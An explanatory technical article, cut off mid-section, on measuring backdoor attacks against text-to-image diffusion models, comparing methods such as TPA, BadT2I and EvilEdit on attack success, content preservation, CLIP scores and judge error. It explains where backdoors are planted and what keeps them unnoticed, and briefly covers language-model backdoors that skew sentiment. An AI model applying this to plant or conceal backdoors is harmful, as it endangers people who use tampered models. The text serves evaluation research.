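# Measuring backdoor attacks on generative models: attack success, fidelity on clean prompts, and weighted scores

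## What a backdoored image generator does, and what has to be measured

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on almost every input, but when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, the model produces an output that the attacker chose in advance, called the target. Researchers first studied backdoors in classifiers, which assign an input to one of a fixed list of categories, and later in generative models, which produce text, images or other media. Much of this later work concerns text-to-image diffusion models, which turn a written description, called the prompt, into a picture.

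Many people and companies build applications on image models downloaded from public sites, and someone who downloads a tampered copy may use it for months without typing the trigger. An evaluation of the backdoor has to measure how often the trigger works and how much the backdoor damages ordinary images. Both matter because users will notice something is wrong with the model if ordinary images are spoiled, and the attacker gains little if the trigger works only once in twenty tries.

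### From a prompt and random noise to an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, its developers take an image $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$, in a proportion that depends on a step number $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so almost nothing of the image remains by the last steps. A neural network receives the noisy image $x_t$, the step number and a numerical representation $c$ of the image's caption, and outputs an estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ of the noise. Training adjusts the network to make the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$ small on average.

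Generation runs in the opposite direction, from noise to image. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, an openly released model from 2022, it goes like this:

1. A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts them into a sequence of vectors.
2. A random number generator, started from a number known as the seed, fills a grid with noise. The grid is a compressed representation of an image, not the pixels themselves.
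3. The denoising network estimates the noise in the grid, and a sampling routine removes part of it. This repeats some tens of times. At every repetition the network's cross-attention layers bring in the vectors from the prompt, and through them the word "dog" influences what takes shape in the grid.
4. A decoder expands the finished grid into pixels.

The same prompt gives a different picture with another seed, so a single image is poor evidence about a backdoor and researchers have to generate many. An attacker can plant a backdoor in the text encoder, the vector for a single token, the whole denoising network, or only its cross-attention layers. The attacks compared below differ mainly in which of these parts they alter, which explains much of the difference in their scores.

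### Why a wrong label is easier to count than a wrong picture

The trigger for a text-to-image model is usually in the prompt. It may be a character from another script that looks like a Latin letter, an invisible character, an invented word, a whole sentence, or an ordinary pair of words such as an adjective and a noun. Some diffusion models take no text, and an attacker can instead use a pattern in the starting noise. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced BadDiffusion, an early attack of this kind, and described its results in terms of "utility", roughly how well the model still does its ordinary job, and "target specificity", how dependably the trigger produces the target.

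Classifiers make the simplest comparison. BadNets, the attack that opened the field, inserted a small patch with a fixed pattern at a fixed place in the picture, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) recount in *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*. Suppose the attacker wants every picture with the patch to receive the label $y^*$. For $N$ test pictures $x_i$, with $x_i \oplus \tau$ standing for picture $i$ plus the trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) of a classifier $f$ is

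$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i \oplus \tau) = y^*\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the label matches and 0 when it does not. The label is the whole output, so nobody has to interpret it, and two laboratories that run the same model on the same pictures will get the same number.

For an image generator $G$, with prompts $p_i$ and starting noise $z_i$, the formula needs one more part:

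$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[J\big(G(p_i \oplus \tau,\, z_i)\big) = \text{target present}\right]$$

The judge $J$ can be a classifier, a vision-language model, a similarity threshold or a person. If the target is a cat, $J$ must also score ambiguous images, such as an animal with a cat's ears and a dog's muzzle, or a dog with a cat behind it. Two judges can therefore give different success rates for the same images.

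Unlike a label, a picture also has contents besides the target. A clean prompt, one without the trigger, has no single correct output to check against, since thousands of different pictures would fit "a dog on a beach".

### Five kinds of target

*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts backdoor attacks on diffusion models into five target types, based on what the attacker wants to appear. Backdoors in classifiers have only one target type. A prompt used in such an attack might be "a dog running on a beach" with a trigger somewhere in it.

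When the target is a fixed image, the backdoored model returns that image whatever else the prompt asks for. This type of target is the most similar to the wrong label in an attack on a classifier. The evaluator has a copy of the target and can measure how far the output is from it, and doesn't need to check whether the output preserves the rest of the prompt's content.

A patch is a small fixed picture within an image that otherwise follows the prompt. For example, a prompt for a dog running on a beach still produces that scene, but with a logo in one corner. Checking for the patch is nearly as easy as checking for a fixed image, but it now also matters whether the rest of the image follows the prompt.

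In an object-replacement attack, a prompt for a dog running on a beach produces a cat instead. The cat should still be running, and the setting should still be a beach. Every seed gives a different cat, so there is no reference picture to compare with, and the judge has to recognise the category.

When a backdoor is meant to add an object, a prompt for a dog should produce both the dog and the added object. An evaluation that checks only for the added object would wrongly count an image without the dog as a success.

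A backdoor that adds a style changes how the image is rendered but not what it shows, for instance by turning it into a painting in the manner of Rembrandt. Style is a matter of degree, so whoever measures the attack has to decide how closely the image must resemble a Rembrandt to count as a success.

The kind of target can matter as much as the method. BadT2I is a family of attacks with a variant for each of several targets. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, its patch variant succeeded in 99.6% of cases, its style variant in 91.3% and its object-replacing variant in 40.3%. These rates come from a copy of the benchmark's model card on AlphaNeural, a third-party site, and were judged by OpenAI's multimodal model GPT-4o. It is unclear from these rates alone whether replacing an object is harder for this family or whether the judge sets a stricter test for cats than for patches. Success rates for patch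 attacks and object attacks should therefore not go into the same ranking.

### What to ask of one attack

The evaluator first measures the attack success rate, which is how often the target appears when the trigger is present. This rate depends on the judge used to decide whether an image contains the target.

Preservation success rate (PSR) measures how much of the triggered prompt's content, apart from the target, still appears in the image. If a backdoor meant to replace dogs with cats turns "a dog running on a beach" into a cat sitting in a photographer's studio, the replacement worked but everything else was lost. This matters to an attacker because a user who gets a cat on a beach may assume the model made an ordinary mistake, but will suspect a fault if the beach has also become a studio.

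Nearly all the prompts users type are clean, so the backdoored model's behavior on them also has to be measured. It may produce worse images than the original model or follow prompts less closely. It may also produce images that are just as good but different from the original's. Clean-prompt fidelity covers all three changes, and no single metric captures them all.

The last thing to measure is how much computing time and data the attack needs. EvilEdit, one of the methods below, changes weights directly and needs no training images. Attacks that borrow personalisation techniques, which hobbyists use to teach a model their own pet or face, need a handful of images and take minutes. Others need a larger set of doctored examples and a full training run. These requirements affect who could carry out the attack, which is separate from how well it works, and minutes and image counts can't be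 converted into percentage points of success.

An attack can do well on any one of these and badly on the next.

### CLIP, a common space for images and texts

Several of the metrics use CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network encodes images and the other encodes text, and both output vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on a very large collection of captioned images, so that an image's vector is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. For example, the vector of a cat photograph is close to that of the words "a photo of a cat".

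Closeness here means the cosine of the angle between the image vector $u$ and the text vector $v$:

$$\text{CLIP score} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The value can run from −1 to 1, but even a well-matched image and caption score far below 1, often around 0.3. Papers frequently multiply the figure by 100. The value is useful for comparing models. If one model's pictures score higher against "a cat" than another's, they are probably more cat-like.

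An evaluator can check whether the backdoor worked by scoring a triggered image against a description of the target. Scoring a clean image against its own prompt shows whether the model still follows instructions. Stable Diffusion v1.5 uses CLIP's text network as its own text encoder, and some attacks tamper with that encoder. The evaluator must therefore compute the scores with an untouched copy of CLIP, or the backdoor will distort them.

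### The BackdoorDM benchmark

Until 2025, researchers evaluated most attacks on diffusion models with their own tests, prompts and judges, which made the attacks hard to compare. Lin and colleagues built a benchmark to compare them, with nine attacks, four defences, three visualisation tools and an evaluation procedure based on a multimodal language model. They posted a first version in February 2025 and a revision in July, and published the work in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference.

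Their object-replacement test runs on Stable Diffusion v1.5, a model that was already old in 2025, so the results are best read as a comparison of methods and not as a statement about current image generators. The backdoor should turn "dog" into "cat". Five methods take part:

- TPA, the target prompt attack from a project named Rickrolling, alters the text encoder so that a prompt with the trigger comes out as if the user had typed the attacker's prompt instead.
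- BadT2I, in its object variant, trains the denoising network further until the trigger makes it draw the target object in place of the one named.
- TI, short for textual inversion, is a personalisation technique that learns a vector for the trigger and ties it to the target.
- DB, short for DreamBooth, is also a personalisation technique, but it trains the denoising network itself on a few pictures of the target.
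- EvilEdit rewrites matrices in the cross-attention layers so that the trigger phrase acts as the target's name would.

For each method, the test measures attack success rate twice, once with the image classifier ViT and once with GPT-4o. The target CLIP score measures how similar triggered images are to a text description of the target. PSR measures how much of a triggered prompt's content survives in the image. GPT-4o also judges clean accuracy (ACC), the share of checks on a clean prompt's content that the image passes. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, while LPIPS compares individual images and is meant to approximate human perception. Lower values of FID and LPIPS mean the images are more similar.

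GPT-4o scored all five methods on three of these measures, so the methods can be compared on them. The figures are percentages from the February 2025 version by Lin and colleagues, and the model card on AlphaNeural lists the same values.

| Method | ASR (GPT-4o): cat appears on triggered prompts | PSR (GPT-4o): other content survives on triggered prompts | ACC (GPT-4o): content is right on clean prompts |
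|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TPA (Rickrolling) | 96.80 | 5.50 | 83.41 |
| BadT2I (object) | 40.30 | 82.19 | 83.94 |
| TI | 88.70 | 30.34 | 84.27 |
| DB | 51.30 | 60.22 | 70.87 |
| EvilEdit | 61.10 | 85.25 | 83.01 |

Higher scores are better for the attacker in every column. TPA leads on attack success, EvilEdit on preservation and TI on clean accuracy. TPA has the most uneven scores. It produces the cat almost every time but loses nearly everything else in the prompt, as one would expect of a method that swaps the whole prompt for another. EvilEdit scores 35.7 points lower than TPA on attack success and 79.75 points higher on preservation (own arithmetic). Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what the attacker needs.

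DB is the only method that another method, EvilEdit, beats on all three columns. Its clean accuracy is also the only one clearly different from the rest. The other four lie within 1.26 points of each other (own arithmetic), which is weak evidence that TI is the best at preserving accuracy on clean prompts. Stable Diffusion v1.5 makes many mistakes without any backdoor, so a clean accuracy of 84 doesn't mean that a backdoor lowered accuracy by 16 points. If TI changes only the trigger's own vector, clean prompts pass through the original weights, so its clean accuracy roughly indicates how the model performs without a backdoor.

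The results also depend on the base model. The card on AlphaNeural also lists Stable Diffusion 2.0, where DB's success rate drops from 51.3% to 4.4% and that of BadT2I's object variant from 40.3% to 8.3%, while TPA still reaches 83.7%. This second set calls for some caution because TI and BadT2I's patch variant have identical success and preservation rates, which looks like a copying error. As the success rate of BadT2I's object variant fell, its preservation rate rose from 82.19% to 91.96%, probably because a backdoor that seldom fires leaves the prompt's other content undisturbed. A high preservation rate can therefore result from an attack that doesn't work.

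## When a generated output counts as a successful attack

Published success rates for the variant of BadT2I that turns dogs into cats differ widely. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack and reported 65.8%. Lin and colleagues trained it again for their benchmark and got 40.3% with GPT-4o as the judge and 24.8% with the image classifier ViT. Both of these figures come from the same backdoored model, so the difference between them is due to the judge. Part of the gap between them and 65.8% may reflect a real difference in how well the attacks worked, because Zhai's team started from Stable Diffusion v1.4 instead of v1.5 and trained with larger batches.

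An attack success rate (ASR) depends on both the attack and the judge used to measure it. Lin's team marks the judge with a subscript, as in $\text{ASR}_{\text{GPT}}$ and $\text{ASR}_{\text{ViT}}$, while Zhai's team writes only ASR. The kind of target determines which judges are available.

### Pixel distance, for fixed images and patches

When the target is a fixed image, the evaluator has a copy $x^*$ and can compare it with the output pixel by pixel. The usual measure is the mean squared error (MSE):

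$$\text{MSE}(x,x^*) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}(x_d - x^*_d)^2$$

$D$ is the number of pixel values, which commonly run from 0 to 1. A perfect copy has an error of 0.

Lin and colleagues averaged this error over 10,000 images for each attack. The averages ranged from 0.0010 for VillanCond, which has a text trigger, to 0.0950 for InviBackdoor, which hides a faint pattern in the starting noise. BadDiffusion's average was 0.0200, which could come from slightly degraded copies of the target throughout, or from mostly perfect copies and a few unrelated images. Its average rises to 0.36 in a setting where the attack largely fails. If a complete miss has an error of about that size, one miss in eighteen images is enough to give an average of 0.02 (own arithmetic).

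To get a success rate from pixel errors, the evaluator sets a threshold $\tau$ and counts an image as a success when its MSE is below $\tau$. If the errors fall into two well-separated groups, almost any threshold between them gives the same rate. If they are spread evenly, the rate depends on $\tau$, and the evaluator should report it for several thresholds.

For a patch, the evaluator compares only the region where the patch should be. Zhai's team did this for a patch of 128 by 128 pixels in the top left corner, on images from 1,000 captions. To see whether the backdoor would survive, they also trained the backdoored model for another 10,000 steps on ordinary data, and found an error of 0.068 afterwards. They call this low, and it probably means the patch usually still appears. But without a threshold, readers can't tell from this error what share of the images still carry the patch.

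A weakness of MSE is that it treats every pixel separately. If the output is the target image moved three pixels to the left, a viewer will hardly notice, but the error can be large wherever the image has sharp edges. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images instead:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,x^*) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x^*}+C_1)(2\sigma_{xx^*}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x^*}^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x^*}^2+C_2)}$$

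Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xx^*}$ the covariance between the two windows. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fraction stable when a window is nearly black or uniform. The first factor falls when one image is brighter than the other, and the second falls when their patterns of light and dark differ. The evaluator averages the result over all windows, and identical images get 1. Computing a success rate from SSIM also requires a threshold. Both measures need a reference image, so neither can check for a target defined only by a description, such as "a cat" or "a watercolour".

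### Classifiers and captions

When a target has no reference image, the evaluator can train a classifier to recognise it. Zhai and colleagues trained one for each of their three kinds of target. For patches, they trained a small network to tell photographs with the patch pasted on from those without it, using COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. For objects, they trained a network on COCO photographs that contained one object or the other, such as dogs or cats. For styles, they trained on images that Stable Diffusion generated from captions with and without the style phrase. The patch and style classifiers reached over 95% accuracy, and the object classifier over 90%.

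Those accuracies may not hold for the generated images. The patch and object classifiers were trained on real photographs, whereas a backdoored model produces synthetic images, some of them malformed in ways that no photograph is. The object classifier also has only two labels, dog and cat, so it has to assign one of them even to an animal that is half dog and half cat, or to an empty sofa.

Using a pretrained classifier avoids having to train one. Lin's team used a ViT that assigns each image one label from ImageNet, a standard set of image categories. They listed all the cat labels and counted an attack as successful when the ViT's label was on that list. This works well when the cat fills the picture, but if a cat lies on a sofa beside a laptop, the ViT may label the image "laptop", and the attack counts as a failure despite the visible cat.

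CLIP can serve as a classifier for any categories the evaluator can put into words. The evaluator writes a short text for each category, computes the similarity $s_k$ between the image and text $k$, and converts the similarities into probabilities:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

The constant $T$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The result depends on the list of texts. If the list has only "a cat" and "a dog", a picture of an empty beach must be matched to one of them, so a sensible list also has an entry for anything else.

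The evaluator can also have a captioning model, such as BLIP, describe the image in a sentence, then search that sentence for the target's name. The captioning model isn't given a list of candidates, so it isn't steered towards the target. But captions are short and leave out small things. A caption may read "a mug on a wooden table" even when the mug has an obvious logo. For small targets, this method therefore tends to give lower attack success rates than a CLIP classifier that has the target among its options. The evaluator also has to decide whether related words count as a match, such as "kitten" for "cat".

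### Questions put to a model or a person

The evaluator can also ask a vision-language model directly whether the target is in the image, instead of searching a caption, as Lin and colleagues did with GPT-4o. For an object-replacement attack, GPT-4o receives the image, the text prompt, the trigger, the target and the name of the object to be replaced. It writes one question, such as "Does this image contain any cat?", and answers yes or no. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. For a patch, the question is whether the patch appears in the image, and for a style, whether the image has that style, such as whether it is a black and white photo. The same run also checks how much of the rest of the prompt still appears in the image.

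This method needs no training for a new target and can handle objects without an ImageNet label, but it has two weaknesses. The evaluator asks only whether a cat is present, so an image with the original dog and a cat behind it counts as a success, even though the attack was supposed to replace the dog. A second question about the dog would distinguish replacement from addition. GPT-4o's instructions also state that it is evaluating an attack and what the attacker wanted. People who expect a cat are more likely to see one in an ambiguous animal, and a language model may behave similarly. An evaluator can test for this by asking about several animals, without naming the target, and comparing the answers.

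Yes/no questions can also detect targets that object classifiers miss. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3 with four kinds of target. In one kind, the action target, the trigger changes what the people or animals in the picture are doing and leaves the rest of the prompt as it was. The same objects are present whether or not the attack works, so the judge has to recognise a relation between them.

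Human raters are slow and expensive, but they are the natural standard for judging what a user would see. They should not know which model produced an image, and the set should include images from the unattacked model. At least two people should rate each image, since their disagreements show how many cases are ambiguous. The percentage of images they agree on can be misleading. Suppose two raters each say "cat" for 90% of the images and agree on 90% of all images. If they answered independently, they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is $(0.90-0.82)/(1-0.82)\approx 0.44$, a mediocre value.

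### Similarity scores that avoid a verdict

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) doubted that a success rate suits generative models, arguing that the behaviour of a backdoored image model is more qualitative than a rate can describe. Their target prompt attack (TPA in the benchmark) sometimes replaces the user's prompt only partly, so some of its content remains in the picture, and a yes-or-no judgement does not record how much. In some cases they had to put the trigger into the prompt more than once to remove the last traces.

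Struppek's team measured the attack in the text encoder first, before any image exists. Let $\tilde E$ be the backdoored encoder, $v$ and $w$ two different prompts, $v\oplus t$ the prompt $v$ with the trigger, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ the cosine similarity. Their z-score is

$$z = \frac{\mu\big[\langle \tilde E(v\oplus t),\tilde E(w\oplus t)\rangle\big]-\mu\big[\langle \tilde E(v),\tilde E(w)\rangle\big]}{\sigma^2\big[\langle \tilde E(v),\tilde E(w)\rangle\big]}$$

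where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance over pairs of prompts. Ordinary prompts about different things have fairly different encodings. If the backdoor works, all triggered prompts have nearly the same encoding, so the first mean is close to 1 and the z-score is high.

This z-score divides by the variance, whereas the textbook z-score divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. If the two means are 0.9 and 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the textbook version gives 6 and this one gives 60. The values can rank attacks on one encoder, but they don't count standard deviations. A high value shows only that the triggered prompts have moved to the same place, which could be the wrong place. The measure makes no sense for a backdoor that adds a style, because "a dog" and "a castle" should stay different after the style is added.

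A second measure covers the question of place. It is the mean similarity between the triggered prompt in the backdoored encoder and the target prompt $y_t$ in the clean encoder $E$:

$$\text{Sim}_{\text{target}} = \mu\big[\langle E(y_t),\tilde E(v\oplus t)\rangle\big]$$

Neither measure involves an image, and experiments by Struppek and colleagues show that an attack can still work when the similarity between encodings drops. Long, elaborate target prompts gave a much lower $\text{Sim}_{\text{target}}$ than short ones, but the model still produced images that followed the target. Putting as many as 32 backdoors into one encoder lowered both measures, but the triggers still worked.

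They therefore also used a clean copy of CLIP to measure how well the finished images matched the target prompt, which gives the target CLIP score. They scored images generated from 100 triggered prompts. For comparison, they generated images directly from the target prompts with the unattacked model, and these averaged 0.3031. This baseline makes the score much easier to interpret because it is roughly what a perfect attack would achieve. But the elaborate target prompts scored higher than the simple ones on this measure and lower on $\text{Sim}_{\text{target}}$. Some texts score higher than others, so target CLIP scores are comparable only between attacks with the same target text and the same version of CLIP.

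Zhai and colleagues compared each triggered image with both the target text, such as "a cat on a beach", and the original text, "a dog on a beach". A successful attack should raise the similarity to the target text and lower the similarity to the original text, which they call the benign CLIP score. Lin and colleagues' benchmark uses the same name for the similarity between a clean prompt and the image it produces. A low benign CLIP score is therefore good for the attacker in Zhai and colleagues' paper but bad for the attacker in Lin and colleagues' benchmark.

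### How well the judges agree

The benchmark's object-replacement test evaluated the same five attacks with two judges and the target CLIP score. The success rates are percentages, and the CLIP scores are multiplied by 100.

| Method | ASR (GPT-4o) | ASR (ViT) | Target CLIP score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TPA (Rickrolling) | 96.80 | 95.40 | 23.88 |
| TI | 88.70 | 76.30 | 19.82 |
| EvilEdit | 61.10 | 37.10 | 26.68 |
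| DB | 51.30 | 43.30 | 21.72 |
| BadT2I (object) | 40.30 | 24.80 | 24.90 |

GPT-4o and the ViT both rank TPA first, TI second and BadT2I last. EvilEdit is ahead of DB by 9.8 points with GPT-4o but behind it by 6.2 with the ViT (own arithmetic). With the target CLIP score, EvilEdit comes first, BadT2I moves from last to second, and TI moves from second to last. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is 0.9 between the two judges, −0.3 between GPT-4o and the target CLIP score, and −0.6 between the ViT and the target CLIP score (own arithmetic). These results show that the CLIP score can't substitute for a success rate, although five methods are too few to establish a negative relationship.

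GPT-4o gives a higher rate than the ViT for every method, by 1.4 points for TPA and 24.0 for EvilEdit (own arithmetic). The gap probably varies because the ViT gives each image only one label. TPA replaces the whole prompt with "A photo of a cat", so the cat is usually alone in the picture and easy to label. EvilEdit leaves most of the scene in place, so the ViT may label furniture or a person instead of the cat. Results on clean prompts support this explanation. When the prompts asked for a dog and contained no trigger, the ViT found a dog in only 48.5% to 54.0% of the images, depending on the method. Stable Diffusion v1.5 is unlikely to leave out the dog half of the time, so the ViT seems to miss many animals that are there, and to miss more of them when an attack preserves the scene. If so, its comparison of EvilEdit with DB is unfair to EvilEdit.

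GPT-4o may err in the other direction, since it also accepts images that contain both animals. Determining which judge is more accurate would take a few hundred human-labeled images for each method.

The target CLIP score differs from both rates partly because Lin's team compared each triggered image with the full target prompt, which describes a whole scene as well as a cat. An image of a dog on a beach matches "a cat on a beach" rather well, because the beach is right and a dog resembles a cat more than most things do. BadT2I can therefore score 24.90 even though GPT-4o finds a cat in only 40.3% of its images. TI usually produces the cat but loses much of the scene, which lowers its score. TPA loses even more of the user's scene but still scores higher than TI, which would make sense if its images were compared with its own fixed prompt, since that prompt doesn't include the user's scene.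 Subtracting each image's similarity to the original text from its similarity to the target text would remove most of the scene's influence and leave the difference between dog and cat.

A success rate and an average can also rank models differently when both are calculated from the same similarities. Suppose one model's images score 0.28 in 60% of cases and 0.14 in the rest, while every image from another model scores 0.24. The averages are 0.224 and 0.24, so the second model looks better. With a threshold of 0.26, the first model succeeds in 60% of cases and the second never does. With a threshold of 0.20, the rates are 60% and 100%. An attacker who needs an unmistakable cat some of the time would choose the first model, despite its lower average.

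### Baselines and the judge's own mistakes

Some images show the target without any backdoor. If the attacker wants to add a car, and the test prompts describe city streets, the unattacked model will draw many cars anyway. Suppose it shows a car in 20% of its images and the backdoored model in 60%. The backdoor can claim at most the images that would otherwise have had no car, so a fairer figure is

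$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0} = \frac{0.60-0.20}{1-0.20} = 0.50$$

where $p_1$ is the rate in the backdoored model and $p_0$ the rate in the unattacked one. The unattacked model should receive the prompts with the trigger in them, because the trigger may have an effect of its own. As Struppek and colleagues recount, earlier work had found that a single non-Latin character can bias the images of a model that nobody has tampered with. Zhai and colleagues list the FID of the unattacked model but no success rate for it. For a cat in place of a dog the missing figure is probably close to zero. For black and white photographs it is harder to guess.

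The judge's mistakes also shift the rate. Sensitivity, $s_e$, is the share of images with the target that the judge accepts, and specificity, $s_p$, is the share of images without the target that it rejects. If the target is really present in a share $p$ of the images, the judge will report

$$q = p\,s_e + (1-p)(1-s_p)$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-(1-s_p)}{s_e+s_p-1}$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 labels 40% of outputs as successful attacks, the true rate is $(0.40-0.10)/0.85$, or about 35%. The same judge would label 10% as successful if the attack never worked and 95% if it always worked. It overestimates the success rate when the true rate is below about 67% and underestimates it when the true rate is higher.

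This correction requires the classifier's accuracy on each class, because the same overall accuracy is compatible with different true success rates. BadT2I's 65.8% success rate comes from an object classifier that was right in over 90% of cases. Suppose it was right in exactly 90%, on equal numbers of dogs and cats. If it was equally accurate on both, the true success rate would be about 70%. If it recognised 98% of the cats but only 82% of the dogs, the true rate would be about 60%, and if those two accuracies were reversed, it would be about 80% (own arithmetic).

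A high success rate allows a rough check on the classifier used to judge the outputs. Zhai's team reported 98.8% for one of their patches but gave their classifier's accuracy only as over 95%. If the classifier had missed 5% of the patches, the reported rate could not have been above about 95%, so its sensitivity on these images must have been about 98.8% or more.

The correction works for comparisons only if the judge has the same error rates on every method's images. Suppose two attacks both produce the cat 60% of the time, and the judge has no false positives. If it detects 95% of cats in close-ups but only 60% in busy scenes, the measured success rate will be 57% for an attack that produces close-ups and 36% for one that preserves a busy scene. This may be what happened with the ViT and EvilEdit. Estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each method, from a hand-labelled sample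 of its images, avoids the problem.

### How many images, and which ones

Even a perfect judge gives a slightly different rate for every new batch of images. For $N$ independent images and a measured rate $\hat p$, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

At a success rate of 40%, the 95% confidence interval from the normal approximation is 30% to 50% with 100 images and 37% to 43% with 1,000. The approximation is inaccurate near 0% and 100%, where Wilson's interval is a better choice. For 98 successes in 100 images, Wilson's interval is 93.0% to 99.4%, so a rate of 98% from 100 images doesn't establish that an attack is better than one with a 95% success rate.

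The benchmark's success rates are all multiples of 0.1%, as they would be with 1,000 images per method. With that many images, the margin of error is 4.3 points for both EvilEdit's 9.8-point lead over DB with GPT-4o as the judge and DB's 6.2-point lead over EvilEdit with the ViT (own arithmetic). Chance would then be unlikely to explain either lead, and the judges' disagreement would be real. With 100 images, the margins would be nearly 14 points, and chance could explain both leads.

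Chen and colleagues attacked all seven possible combinations of Stable Diffusion 3's three text encoders to find the smallest one whose success rate matches that of attacking all three. With few test images, a combination whose true success rate is ten points lower can easily appear to match, and the search will then return too few encoders.

The formula assumes independent images, and images from the same prompt usually aren't independent. A short prompt about a dog may trigger the backdoor with nearly every seed, while a long one with three other animals hardly ever does. If the evaluator generates $m$ images for each prompt, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes for one prompt, then $N$ images are worth only about

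$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 100 prompts with ten seeds each and a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 images are worth about 270. The margin at a rate of 40% is then nearly 6 points instead of 3. It is better to generate one image for each of 1,000 prompts than ten for each of 100.

Confidence intervals apply only to the prompts and settings tested, and changing either can affect the results more than chance does. BiBadDiff, an attack that tampers with part of the training data, had a success rate of only 34.1% in the benchmark. Lin and colleagues suggest the prompts may be the reason. Earlier tests of BiBadDiff used a simple template, "A photo of a" followed by a category name, whereas the benchmark used longer, more realistic descriptions.

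Whether an attack works can depend on the sampler, the routine that turns the network's noise estimates into an image. Lin's team ran BadDiffusion with its original sampler and got an error of 0.0200 relative to the target image. With DDIM, a faster and widely used sampler, the error was 0.36. Clean images improved at the same time, with FID falling from 18.21 to 14.46, so the attack did not fail because of a general drop in image quality. VillanDiffusion's error rose from 0.03 to 0.14 with each of three other samplers, while TrojDiff's stayed at 0.07 when the team switched it to DDIM. Users choose samplers for speed and may never run the one the attacker expected. A success rate for a single sampler is therefore a poor guide to how often the backdoor would work in practice.

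Software that handles the prompt before it reaches the model has a similar effect. Zhai and colleagues used ONION, a filter that deletes words that look out of place, on prompts for a model with a patch backdoor. The success rate fell from 97.8% to 82.2% at the filter's mildest setting and to 17.8% at its strictest, which also made ordinary images much worse.

An attack's success can also vary between training runs. Struppek's team repeated their experiments five or ten times with different triggers and targets, and in one setting a single outlier accounted for most of the variation in $\text{Sim}_{\text{target}}$. An evaluator can't measure this variation from one trained model, even with thousands of images, and so has to train several to make a claim about the method rather than about one backdoored model.

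### Frequency and severity

The target of a backdoor in a language model is often a tendency, such as writing unfavourably about a company whenever the trigger appears. A success rate can't measure how strong that tendency is, because a yes-or-no judgement scores a mildly cool reply the same as a viciously hostile one.

One remedy is to have a language model rate the sentiment of every reply, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. Another is to use a reward model, a network trained to predict which replies people prefer, and to measure how far its score falls when the trigger is present. If $R$ is the score, $y_i$ the reply to prompt $i$ and $y_i^{\tau}$ the reply to the same prompt with the trigger, the average severity is

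$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[R(y_i)-R(y_i^{\tau})\big]$$

Suppose one backdoor lowers the sentiment of 90% of replies by one point, and another lowers the sentiment of 20% of replies by eight points. If any drop counts as a success, the success rates are 90% and 20%. If only drops of three points or more count, the rates are 0% and 20%. The average drops across all replies are 0.9 and 1.6 points. The first backdoor might shift opinion slowly without anyone noticing, while the second would produce occasional replies that users complain about. Showing this difference requires the full distribution of drops rather than any single figure.

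A large drop in a reward model's score doesn't prove that the attacker got the intended result. A backdoor that makes the generative model produce gibberish will also lower the score sharply, even though the gibberish expresses no hostility.

Attacks on images also vary in severity. Lin's definition of a patch attack includes patterns that cover the whole picture and are blended in at partial strength. At 5% strength, every image might contain the pattern without it being visible. If success were judged by pixel error, every output could then count as a successful attack, even though human raters would count none.

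## What the backdoor does to the rest of a triggered prompt, and to prompts that resemble it

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) argue in *BAGM* that people usually look at the images they generate, so they will easily notice an attack that produces something unrelated to the prompt. Yang, Ning and colleagues (2026) add in *Semantic-Preserving Multi-Object Coexistence* that software can also detect such an attack by using an object detector to compare an image's contents with the prompt.

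Both arguments are plausible, but the two teams scored their images with classifiers and detectors, not human viewers, so their results don't show how often a user would become suspicious. Untampered image generators also leave out requested things, so a user may dismiss one missing beach as an ordinary error and try another seed. A third unrequested cat in a row would be harder to explain. How much of the prompt survives is therefore only an indirect measure of how noticeable an attack is.

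### The preservation success rate, step by step

Lin and colleagues, who introduced the preservation success rate (PSR), had GPT-4o calculate it for each image. One example in their instructions to GPT-4o is a prompt for a young man holding a cat on the street, with the trigger just before "cat". The backdoor is supposed to replace the cat. GPT-4o receives the image and the prompt and works through three steps:

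1. It lists the content of the prompt, leaving out the trigger, the cat and any description of the cat. That leaves "man", "young man" and "street".
2. It turns each item into a question, such as "Does this image contain any young man?", and answers yes or no from the image.
3. It divides the number of yes answers by the number of questions. If the man in the image is old, the answers are yes, no and yes, and the image scores 2/3.

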